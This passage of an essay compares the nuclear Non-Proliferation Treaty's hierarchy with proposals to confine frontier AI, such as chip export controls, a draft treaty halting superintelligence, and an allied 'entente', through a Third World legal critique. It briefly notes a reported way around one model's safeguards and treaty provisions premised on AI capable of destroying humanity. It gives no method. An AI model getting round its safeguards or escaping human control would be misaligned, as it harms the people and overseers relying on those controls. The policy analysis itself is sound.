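The Australian scholar Hedley Bull defended a wider role for great powers in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He argued that they can help keep order by preserving a balance among themselves, containing crises and limiting wars. He defined great powers partly by the special rights and duties that other states recognize them as having, so his account is close to Simpson's legalized hegemony. Unlike Simpson, who criticizes this special status, Bull thought it might be worth having for the sake of order.

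Bull also argued that great powers can hold this role only while other states accept it as legitimate. They lose that acceptance if they cause disorder, ignore demands for just change, or deny rising powers a share in management. He advised great powers not to spell out the full extent of their special position, because formally equal states would resent being openly ranked. In 1980, as relations between the superpowers worsened, he argued in "The Great Irresponsibles?" that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was then well suited to the role.

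The NPT departs from Bull's advice against explicit rank, since its text defines the privileged class. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is plainly a disorderly act, and the five weapon states showed how they treat demands for change when they jointly removed disarmament commitments from the 2026 conference draft. But the weaker states extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and nearly all of them remain in it. If legitimacy depends on acceptance, the regime has not yet failed Bull's test, though some states may accept it because they have no better offer.

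Defenders of the recognized nuclear-weapon states sometimes describe them as responsible trustees who hold dangerous weapons for everyone's benefit. But trustees normally answer to the people they serve, and a court can remove them. The recognized weapon states face no such check. The United States tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands while it was the islands' legal trustee.

### Did the treaty slow the spread?

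In March 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine a world of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states in the 1970s. More than sixty years later there are nine. Kennedy may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb, so the difference does not show that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty worked. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, says that in the treaty's first fifty years only North Korea withdrew, and no country produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The second claim is slightly overstated, since American intelligence believed that North Korea had separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs before it left.

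Statistical studies have trouble isolating the treaty's effect because governments choose whether to join, and those that never wanted weapons join more readily. Suppose that 10 of 100 states want the bomb and start programmes, and that the treaty changes nobody's behaviour. If the other 90 states all join, along with 2 of the 10, the treaty will look extremely effective, because only 2 of its 92 members will have programmes, compared with all 8 non-members.

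CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes other kinds of member for which the treaty matters. One government wants the bomb but joins under pressure from allies, and inspections and the threat of sanctions or force then hold it back. Another inherits membership from leaders with different views and hesitates to withdraw because withdrawing would reveal its plans. All of these members may look the same from the outside, since a government that wants a bomb has good reason to deny it. The article reports that 6 of 13 quantitative studies found less proliferation among members, while the other 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship.

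Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve the selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then matched members' country-years (one country in one year) with non-members' country-years that were similar on this and other measures. In the matched sample, the estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members, a reduction of roughly five-sixths.

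If governments hid a wish for weapons that the data do not capture, the matched pairs were less alike than they seemed. CSIS notes that, according to the study's own checks, a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. It still doubts that statistics can ever settle the matter, even with better data on secret programmes, because nobody can assign treaty membership at random. Comparing members with non-members may also miss some of the treaty's benefit, because export rules that the treaty encouraged made a bomb harder to build for non-members such as India and Pakistan too.

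Pressure from a powerful ally could also explain both why a state joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and why it stopped seeking nuclear weapons. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while it was trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to reconsider its security ties, and South Korea cancelled the purchase the next year. Researchers using a statistical model might mistake the effect of American pressure for an effect of the treaty.

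Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's "Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" (2015) builds on this kind of pressure, using a formal model to explain the regime as a deal between the superpowers. In the model, each superpower wants to stop the other's allies from getting the bomb but is tempted to be lenient with its own. If both are lenient, weapons spread in both camps and each superpower loses some of its advantage. They do better if each restrains its own side, provided each can see that the other is doing the same. A common rule with inspectors makes cheating easier to notice, and help with civilian technology reduces what other states give up by complying. When the superpowers cooperate, a state that wants the bomb can no longer play one against the other.

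Some of the history fits the collusion model. Nye, in *The U.S. and Soviet Stakes in Nuclear Nonproliferation*, calls nonproliferation the oldest area of arms-control cooperation between the two countries, going back to the creation of the IAEA in the 1950s. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States about a suspected South African test site in the Kalahari desert. Both countries and Western Europe then put pressure on South Africa, which did not carry out the test. But a model can show only that collusion could have slowed the spread of weapons, not how much it did. Ireland and the non-aligned states also had their own reasons for wanting the treaty.

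If Coe and Vaynman are right, great-power collusion produced both the regime's success and its hierarchy. Defenders can credit that collusion with preventing new arsenals, while a TWAIL critic can describe it as two empires agreeing on how to manage everyone else. The theory also implies that enforcement weakens when the great powers quarrel, as they have over Iran. The five nuclear-weapon states now seem to cooperate more easily to protect their own privileges than to enforce the rules against others.

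Some sceptics object to the treaty for reasons other than inequality. In *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty's Untapped Potential to Prevent Proliferation*, Sokolski finds it hard to see why the treaty, as governments now interpret it, deserves much support as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He blames how most foreign ministries, including those of Iran and the United States, read the right to peaceful technology in Article IV. Ethiopia and India wanted more from that article, so a change that satisfied Sokolski would make the bargain worse for many of the states that already consider it unfair.

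### Danger, benefit and fairness

People in this debate often treat three separate questions as one: whether the regime reduces danger, whether weaker states gain from it, and whether its privileges are fair. Even if the regime reduces danger, weaker states may not gain from it, and its privileges may be unfair.

The evidence on danger favours defenders of unequal rules, at least on the spread of weapons. The American lawyer Richard Falk objects that the NPT approach works against disarmament, because arms control leaves the distribution of power unchanged and makes challenging it seem less urgent. If he is right, the treaty may have prevented some small arsenals while helping the large ones survive. We cannot tell from Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures which effect matters more, because they measure attempts to get nuclear weapons rather than the risk of nuclear war.

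A weaker state whose neighbour would otherwise have built a bomb gains a great deal from unequal nuclear rules, while one whose main enemy is a recognized weapon state may gain very little. Joining does not prove that a state benefited, because a state that joined under pressure may only have judged that refusing would be worse. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* groups the existing explanations for joining under national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits that come with the treaty, and domestic politics.

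Fairness concerns how the regime divides its benefits and burdens. The numbers in the example below are invented, and higher is better. The unarmed state represents many others in the same position.

| Arrangement | Armed state | Unarmed state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Unequal treaty | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Treaty with a disarmament timetable and inspection of both sides | 8 | 6 | 14 |

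The unarmed state gains from the unequal treaty, because 4 is better than 2, and it would be foolish to refuse if the only alternative were no treaty. But it can still complain, because the third arrangement creates the same total benefit and divides the gain over no treaty evenly. Each side gains 4 points, instead of 6 for the armed state and 2 for the unarmed one, and the armed state is still much better off than with no treaty. The armed state may be able to insist on the unequal version because the unarmed states decide one by one, and a single refusal does it little harm. In that case, its larger share reflects bargaining power, and it would need some other reason to call the division fair.

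The complaint depends on whether the third arrangement was available. If equal terms would have left the armed state with only 3 points, it would have preferred no treaty, and the unarmed state would have got 2. Defenders of the NPT can argue that this was the position in 1968, when neither superpower was offering to disarm. But the nuclear-armed states could have made the terms more equal without giving up any warheads, for example by accepting inspectors at all their civilian sites. Defenders therefore have to justify each privilege separately, rather than point to the benefits of the treaty as a whole.

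The Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots* also questions the complaint that nuclear rules are unfair. It observes that debates about nuclear proliferation use the moral language of unfairness more than debates about the gaps other military technologies opened between states seem to have done. One difference is that the NPT put the nuclear gap into law and attached a promise to disarm. According to *Is the NPT unraveling?*, the treaty had to include that promise because governments at the time widely understood that other states were unlikely to forgo the bomb indefinitely while a select group kept it. A state without nuclear weapons can therefore complain of a broken promise even if it thinks the original terms were fair.

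France, a rich country, has also made this complaint. Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* quotes a note from the French embassy in Washington saying that the draft treaty "sanctions the supremacy of some countries over the rest". France nevertheless accepted its place among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states when it joined in 1992. But poorer states have pressed the complaint longest. *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013) says that, for much of the developing world, the regime's problems are overwhelmingly about justice, and that it is difficult to find another security regime where justice is more central.

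### Criticisms of TWAIL and its replies

TWAIL scholars are well equipped to discuss fairness, but a defender of the NPT can reasonably ask what they would replace the treaty with. Two legal scholars who share many of TWAIL's concerns have raised similar doubts about its work as a whole.

In *TRAIL-ing TWAIL* (2014), John Haskell finds a paradox in TWAIL scholars' claim that international law perpetuates inequality and oppression, since they also regularly present it as a force that can free formerly colonized peoples. He uses post-Marxist scholarship and other disciplines to identify blind spots in the school's central arguments. A Marxist would suspect that a history centred on the colonizer and the colonized pays too little attention to capital, which also divides people within each country. In the nuclear field, such a critic would ask who profits from uranium, reactors and weapons contracts,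 including companies and officials in the Third World.

The charge about capitalism applies to some TWAIL scholars more than others. It hardly fits Chimni's Marxist work, and Gathii has written a book on war and commerce. Anghie and Chimni acknowledge that their project may look paradoxical, but they argue that one might build a law that lives up to its ideals by exposing the existing law's violent origins. This is a reasonable answer, because a small state suing a nuclear power can believe both that the Court is biased and that a favourable judgment would help. But Mohsen al Attar, also a TWAIL scholar, has complained that his colleagues denounce international law for serving European brutality and then rescue it, sometimes in the same lecture.

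In her 2023 article *Let Us All Agree to Die a Little*, Modirzadeh accepts TWAIL's diagnosis but argues that the school has not kept its promises. In her reading, TWAIL has three aims: to tell the truth about law and empire, to imagine a better law, and to bring it about. She thinks it has succeeded at the first and has mostly repeated that success for twenty-five years. She finds no agreed political goals, few proposals on legal doctrine or institutions, and no training for judges or government lawyers. A legal adviser to a Middle Eastern state told her that TWAIL was "totally useless" for his work. He said he already knew international law was a means of control and wanted to know what to do about it.

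Her evidence from practitioners is mixed, and it comes from conversations, not a systematic survey. One lawyer who had worked on cases that TWAIL scholars celebrate said their articles had influenced his approach, although a court would not normally consult such material. Several others said they had agreed with the critique but then found no next step.

Modirzadeh also says that TWAIL has largely turned away from the Third World state. When the second generation of scholars shifted its focus from governments to peoples, it did not work out what part the state should play in a better legal order. As a result, TWAIL scholars have no settled view of when these governments should have more power, though they know that the governments can be oppressive. This matters for weapons treaties because only states negotiate them, and a government that oppresses its citizens may also be their only representative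 at the talks.

Her account also lacks a theory of legitimate political violence. Someone who condemns the NPT's two classes of states should be able to say whether a threatened Third World state may build a bomb. Weeramantry and Biswas would say no, since both reject nuclear weapons for everyone. But their answer gives a government no clear guidance on how to protect itself while its enemies remain armed.

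TWAIL scholars have several replies. Gathii has said that they criticize in order to build, and that their reform proposals are as bold as their critiques. *Introduction to Symposium on Theorizing TWAIL Activism* describes a shared commitment to practical as well as intellectual struggle, but notes that the roles TWAIL scholars could play in such struggles have been little studied. Some have served as independent UN experts, including E. Tendayi Achiume on racism, Michael Fakhri on the right to food and Obiora Okafor on international solidarity. Modirzadeh answers that these posts belong to the human rights system the school has criticized most sharply, and that nobody has explained how holding them advances a distinct TWAIL programme. Parmar (2024), in *Let us Agree to Disagree*, welcomes Modirzadeh's article as a prompt for self-examination but expects TWAIL scholars to agree with only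 a little of it.

Defenders of the school can also argue that twenty-five years is a short time to change a legal order that took centuries to form, or that changing how people teach and understand law is itself a political act. Modirzadeh accepts that changing legal teaching and understanding would be a coherent aim for an academic network, but objects that it is much smaller than the aims TWAIL advertises to students who want to help their countries.

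In arms control, her charge is mostly fair. Galindo's proposals for the World Court are specific enough for a government to adopt, but diplomats and campaigners produced the TPNW, and the Marshall Islands' lawsuits came from anti-nuclear organizations. A thin programme does not make the criticism of the NPT wrong, since a critic can show that a rule is unjust without drafting a better one. Anyone who did draft one would have to choose between conflicting demands. Trivedi demands civilian technology, Singh defends India's bomb, and Biswas objects to both weapons and reactors. All three oppose the existing hierarchy, but a general commitment to the peoples of the Third World is not enough to settle which of their positions to adopt.

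## Proposals to confine frontier AI to a few states or firms

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence borrow openly from the nuclear order. One is presented as a Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for AI, and another has a preamble modeled on the NPT's. They concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies train these systems by having computers adjust billions of numerical settings until the system performs well on huge amounts of data. The amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is a rough guide to how capable the system will be. Most proposals therefore try to control either the size of training runs or the supply of the specialized chips that do the arithmetic.

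### Who has the computing power

An incumbent is a state or firm that already builds frontier AI when a restriction is adopted. Today the incumbents are a handful of American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and a few Chinese ones, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of China's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, it estimates that the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

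Computing power is at least as concentrated. In 2025 Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, working with the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the AI supercomputers in their data, China 15 per cent and all other countries 10 per cent. These shares are approximate because the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total. The same year, researchers at Oxford University found that only 32 countries had data centres specialized for AI.

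Even fewer places can make the chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines they require. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) names five places that dominate the supply chain: Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Belfield notes that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. China is building its own supply chain, but in 2024 Belfield thought it was years, if not decades, from self-sufficiency.

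Cost further limits who can train frontier models. Belfield put the cost of a frontier training run at $10–100 million in 2024 and expected it to reach $10–100 billion within a decade if the trend continued. At those prices, universities, start-ups and most governments could not afford one.

### Chips for certified states

Belfield's plan makes the supply of chips conditional on regulation. A government would require its own AI companies to give notice of frontier training runs, assess their risks, protect the finished models from theft and submit them for testing. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set common safeguards and certify national regulatory systems that met them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state without a certified system. The NPT similarly makes nuclear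 exports conditional on safeguards.

An uncertified state would lose access to a small class of chips. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that these made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so phones, cars and ordinary servers would be unaffected. But new generations appear so quickly that a stockpile would soon be out of date, and the state's companies could not stay at the frontier without further imports. The state could regain access by meeting the safeguards, after which the participating states would reassess it.

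Enforcement would start with exporters giving each chip a unique identity and recording its transfers in a registry, then auditing the chain of owners. Later chips might contain hardware that reveals their location, or that slows or stops them unless an outside party keeps renewing a cryptographic approval. The approval requirement could let suppliers cut off a buyer even after delivery.

Belfield says the agreement needs the active participation of only a small group because production is so concentrated. He considers an agency made up of American allies, without China, more likely than a universal one. He also argues that the scheme would offer China a way to obtain advanced chips, which the American export controls in force when he wrote did not. He expects the agreement to be criticized, as the NPT has been, for creating an unfair divide, and names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates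 as importers that might resent it.

### A general halt led by two states

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published a draft treaty in November 2025. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They think that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe and that the halt might have to last decades.

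The ban covers every party, including the United States and China, so the draft has no class of states that may build superintelligence. Its main limits depend on the size of a training run:

- below 10²² FLOP, no approval is needed
- from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval and must accept monitoring
- above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is forbidden, apart from specific exceptions for uses judged safe, such as medical technology

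The upper limit is below the 2025 frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as much computation, and between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them extensively. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, since these would let developers achieve more with the same computation. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that could keep offering their existing models but could no longer do frontier research.

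Within 120 days, each party would have to move every large cluster of AI chips into declared facilities open to monitoring. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and about two years to reach the upper one. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were.

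The draft gives most of the authority to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, appoints the head of the technical body that runs the system, and can admit other members. Either country can veto the technical body's decisions. Inspectors from both countries must be present for any training run between the two limits and approve it in writing. A Brazilian university would therefore normally need the consent of an American and a Chinese official to train a medium-sized model. Scher and colleagues say this structure reflects where power over AI lies, and that the council might later include other states with influence over AI development.

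Parties outside the council can raise complaints, recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The council may also invite them to its discussions. According to the notes to the draft, amendments need substantial support from the parties, but under Article XIV they take effect once the council's members agree. With the council's initial membership, two governments could change the obligations of all the others.

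The draft treats non-parties more severely. Parties would by default refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. Parties would also need authorization to sell non-parties other processors made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which covers many ordinary modern chips. A non-party could still rent monitored chips in a party's data centre over the internet, though the drafters mention banning this too in their notes. They present access to chips as an incentive to join and say economic sanctions may be appropriate where stronger incentives are needed.

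Article XII authorizes "Protective Actions" against anyone, including non-parties, when there is credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on facilities. The acting state should normally try sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council first. It must use no more force than necessary, explain its action publicly and stop when the threat ends. It may not use the article as a pretext for annexation or regime change. Other parties agree not to retaliate against a proper action or treat it as aggression. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

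A party can leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, the same ground the NPT uses. But it must first give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or let the others disable them, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond the withdrawal clauses they could readily find in earlier treaties.

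Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the chips but is unlikely to be accepted as a party. The drafters suggest that it declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear facilities through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

None of the eight arms-control and environmental regimes Finke surveyed contains a specific test for terminating the whole agreement. For a halt agreed among NATO's members and China, he recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organization works out the conditions for safe development. After that, the limits on training would rise as those conditions were met. He would also let a state withdraw with four months' notice, about the time the fastest large data centre took to build, because signatories might need to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

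### A coalition that goes ahead

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that democracies form an "entente" to lead in powerful AI. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, develop the technology quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of other countries in exchange for supporting its strategy. Amodei hoped that even the coalition's adversaries would eventually decide they were better off accepting the same offer than continuing to compete.

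Scher and colleagues class this essay among plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents". In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark says that the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, also uses the word "entente", and that others privately call the strategy "hegemony". Tegmark rejects the strategy as contrary to American security interests. According to The Decoder, Amodei's central demand in a later essay, from January 2026, was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

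Belfield describes a more organized form of privileged group, a single project in which the United States, its allies and leading Western companies would carry out frontier training runs together. Possible members include Britain, the European Union, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, which sorted partner countries into three tiers by how much they paid. Each tier had different access to the technology and a different place in the queue for aircraft. The AI project would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, and then absorb the remaining projects.

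Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, but he leaves room for agreements with adversaries at the end. He rates the allied project as more legitimate and safer than a private or purely American one, but less secure than an American one and less feasible than either. He counts sharing the project's benefits widely, including with non-members, as part of legitimacy.

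The table compares the main design of each type. Amodei's essay was meant as a strategy, not a draft treaty, so it leaves some terms open.

| | Secure Chips Agreement | Draft halt agreement | Amodei's entente |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A certified national system for regulating frontier AI | Acceptance of the limits and inspections; open to all states | Democracies first, then countries that support their strategy |
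| Exit | No procedure given; loss of certification ends imports of top chips | Twelve months' notice and surrender or disabling of large chip clusters | No rule given |
| Duration | No end date given | Unlimited | No fixed term; the lead may be temporary |
| Who decides | The agency certifies; participating states control exports | The United States and China, by consensus | The coalition |
| What outsiders receive | Ordinary chips, and top chips once certified | Possible remote use of monitored chips | A share of the benefits in return for support; adversaries are denied chips |

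### Ranking countries for chips

The United States briefly adopted a formal ranking of countries for access to chips. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It built on controls that had restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, but it covered the whole world and divided countries into three tiers.

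The American government alone decided which of the three tiers each country belonged to. The first tier was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. Exporters could not sell these chips to the third tier, which was made up of about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Iran and Russia. Every other country was in the middle tier, with a ceiling of about 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027. Small orders did not count towards the ceiling, approved companies could buy more, and a government that agreed to align its security rules with American ones could double its country's allowance. The middle tier included India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, so being a democracy or a NATO member did not guarantee a place in the first.

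Most of the rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to a second tier.

No rule of the same scope replaced it that year. The administration instead promoted exports of complete American AI technology packages and negotiated with governments individually. In November 2025 it allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Belfield had expected these two countries to object to conditional supply. China has also been able to buy some less advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, under licence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human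 control of military SI*. Under this approach, a country's access depends on a licence or a bargain with Washington, and there is no published tier showing in advance how much it can buy.

### Models for trusted partners

In June 2026 the United States extended its controls from chips to finished AI models. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic restricted it to a limited group because it could find and exploit software weaknesses. American officials had learned of a possible way around Fable's safeguards.

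On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. The order applied by nationality as well as by location, so an Indian engineer in Anthropic's San Francisco office would have lost access. Anthropic said that it could not separate its users by nationality at such short notice and switched off both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic also disputed the reason for the order, saying that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

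The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The legal basis was also new. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the Commerce Department relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. It treated giving someone access to a model as an export, even though the model stayed on American computers.

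On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not address exemptions for Fable 5. Anthropic described the organizations approved to use Mythos as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The same day, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had shared the partners' names with officials. It called this a short-term step and expected to make the models more widely available within weeks.

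These arrangements confined the strongest cyber capabilities to selected organizations rather than to a class of states. A company or public body needed approval from the developer and the Commerce Department to gain access, and a further letter could change the terms. A foreign hospital or power company outside the group could use Anthropic's older models but could not use Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

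### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was to meet by November. The name is misleading because President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while the drafters of the halt agreement mean a future system far more capable than humans. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, which closely match except that the Chinese version says simply "AI". The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

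The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that work on a US-China AI dialogue had begun by 11 November. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said each side would be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes a more general account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

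None of these announcements limits the training of AI models or restricts what other countries may build. They describe no procedure for a third state to join, no fixed term and no rule for leaving. The two governments alone decide what to discuss, and other states would benefit only indirectly, if the talks made an accident or a war less likely.

The dialogue is therefore much weaker than the halt agreement, although the same two countries lead both. During the same visit to Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

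## How the critique applies to the AI proposals

TWAIL scholars and other writers from formerly colonized countries have criticized how companies build AI and how governments regulate it. They have said much less about plans to confine AI. Applying the critique of arms control to those plans therefore means inferring from the nuclear case, and TWAIL scholars might apply it differently.

### Southern writing on AI

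*TWAILing AI Governance* (Effoduh and Mudeyi, 2025) argues that AI continues a colonial pattern in which a few powers control knowledge and technology and everyone else consumes the results. Companies based mostly in rich countries collect data from Africans and give little back. Contractors in Kenya pay low wages to workers who review disturbing material so that AI systems can learn from it. Investment treaties may limit an African government's ability to regulate these companies.

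Effoduh and Mudeyi also complain that officials in Brussels, Washington and Beijing write the main rules with little or no African input, and they compare these rules to the legal codes that colonial powers transplanted. Their examples are the OECD's AI principles and the European Union's AI Act, which support the complaint about Western governments better than the one about Beijing, since China belongs to neither the OECD nor the EU. Effoduh and Mudeyi want international law to recognize each country's control over its data, more cooperation among African states, and fair representation in the bodies that set standards. They do not discuss chip controls or limits on training.

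Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, come closer to a standard for judging proposals. They draw on TWAIL and John Rawls's theory of justice to ask who benefits from AI, who bears its burdens, who has a say in setting standards, and whether poorer countries gain capacity of their own. Other critical work, such as *Artificial intelligence colonialism*, focuses on labour, environmental damage and human rights.

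Two networks of civil society groups from developing countries made similar demands in a joint statement in July 2026, before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, reports their view that the current course of AI innovation has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". They asked for a public computing facility that researchers in developing countries could use, and for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental law under which richer countries take on heavier duties.

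The same groups called for a worldwide moratorium on selling or using certain high-risk systems, including spyware, social scoring and autonomous weapons, so they do not oppose all restrictions. Their moratorium would restrict these types of system in every country, without sorting countries into classes.

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) start from the dangers of AI instead of unequal access to it. They expect future systems to do disproportionate harm in countries with weak institutions, frequent armed conflict and economies that depend on cheap labour. They do not write as TWAIL scholars, but they share TWAIL's concern for peoples, and both sides of the argument about confinement can use their evidence.

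Qiao-Franco and Javadi come closest to addressing confinement directly. In *Bridging the Gap between the North and South*, they observe that developed countries draw civilian AI research into defence while imposing strict access controls to keep their military advantage. Belfield cites a critic of the NPT when he warns of an unfair divide.

### Who takes part in making AI rules

Participation figures give some support to the complaint about rule-making. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. Chesterman, the body's principal researcher, reports in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) that only the seven rich countries of the G7 had joined all of them, while a hundred other states had joined none. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly finds that only a few states take part continuously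 in the most significant collaborations.

These figures cover only the most prominent initiatives, and selective groups such as the G7 and the OECD adopted some of the main documents. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) found 327 policy documents and press releases on AI from four bodies between 2015 and 2024: the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC, and the G20. They conclude that most of the world is building its own rules around practical problems such as farming and informal work. The United States and China both belong to APEC and the G20, so only the 184 documents from the African Union and ASEAN come from bodies without an incumbent state. Even so, those documents show that these countries are not passive.

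Regional bodies cannot decide who gets the inputs to AI. ASEAN can tell its members how to use AI in schools, but it cannot make Taiwan export chips or the Netherlands export the machines that make them. The proposals to confine frontier AI depend on controlling those inputs, so experience in writing regional rules would give poorer states little say in the proposals.

### Five questions from the nuclear case

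The nuclear record suggests five questions to ask about any proposed restriction:

1. Does the law let one class of states have what it forbids to others? The NPT does this through its 1967 cut-off, while the TPNW has the same prohibition for every party.
2. Who writes the rules and certifies compliance? The Nuclear Suppliers Group set terms for countries that had no part in its decisions, and IAEA inspectors have a right of entry only in the lower class of states.
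3. Does the treatment of outsiders depend on their character or their conduct? Colonial lawyers asked whether a society was civilized. The waiver for India rewarded particular promises, but no other country could qualify by making them.
4. Do incumbents owe a duty in return, with a date and a way to enforce it? Article VI of the NPT has neither.
5. Can the hierarchy end? The non-nuclear states lost some of their leverage in 1995, when they extended the NPT without a time limit.

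The five questions measure only how hierarchical a plan is, so a plan that does badly on all of them might still prevent a disaster, and a perfectly equal plan might do nothing useful.

| Question | Secure Chips Agreement | Draft halt agreement | Amodei's entente |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged class in law? | Certified states may buy top chips; any state may apply | No class may train above the limit, but owners keep existing models | Yes, the coalition |
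| Who writes and certifies? | Probably an agency of American allies | The United States and China | The coalition |
| Character or conduct? | Conduct on paper; alliances may matter in practice | Conduct for the use of force; membership for chip sales | Form of government, then support for the coalition |
| Dated, enforceable duty on incumbents? | To regulate their own companies; no date | Yes, to stop, though mainly they police each other | No |
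| Can it end? | For a single state, yes; for the system, no date | Yes, but on conditions still to be settled | Only if the coalition chooses |

### Conditional supply

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement sets the same condition for every state, which is an improvement on listing states by name. But the same terms can still affect states unequally, as they do in investment treaties. A country that imports all its chips would lose its supply if it failed certification. If the United States failed, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cut off the country that protects them, which is hard to imagine.

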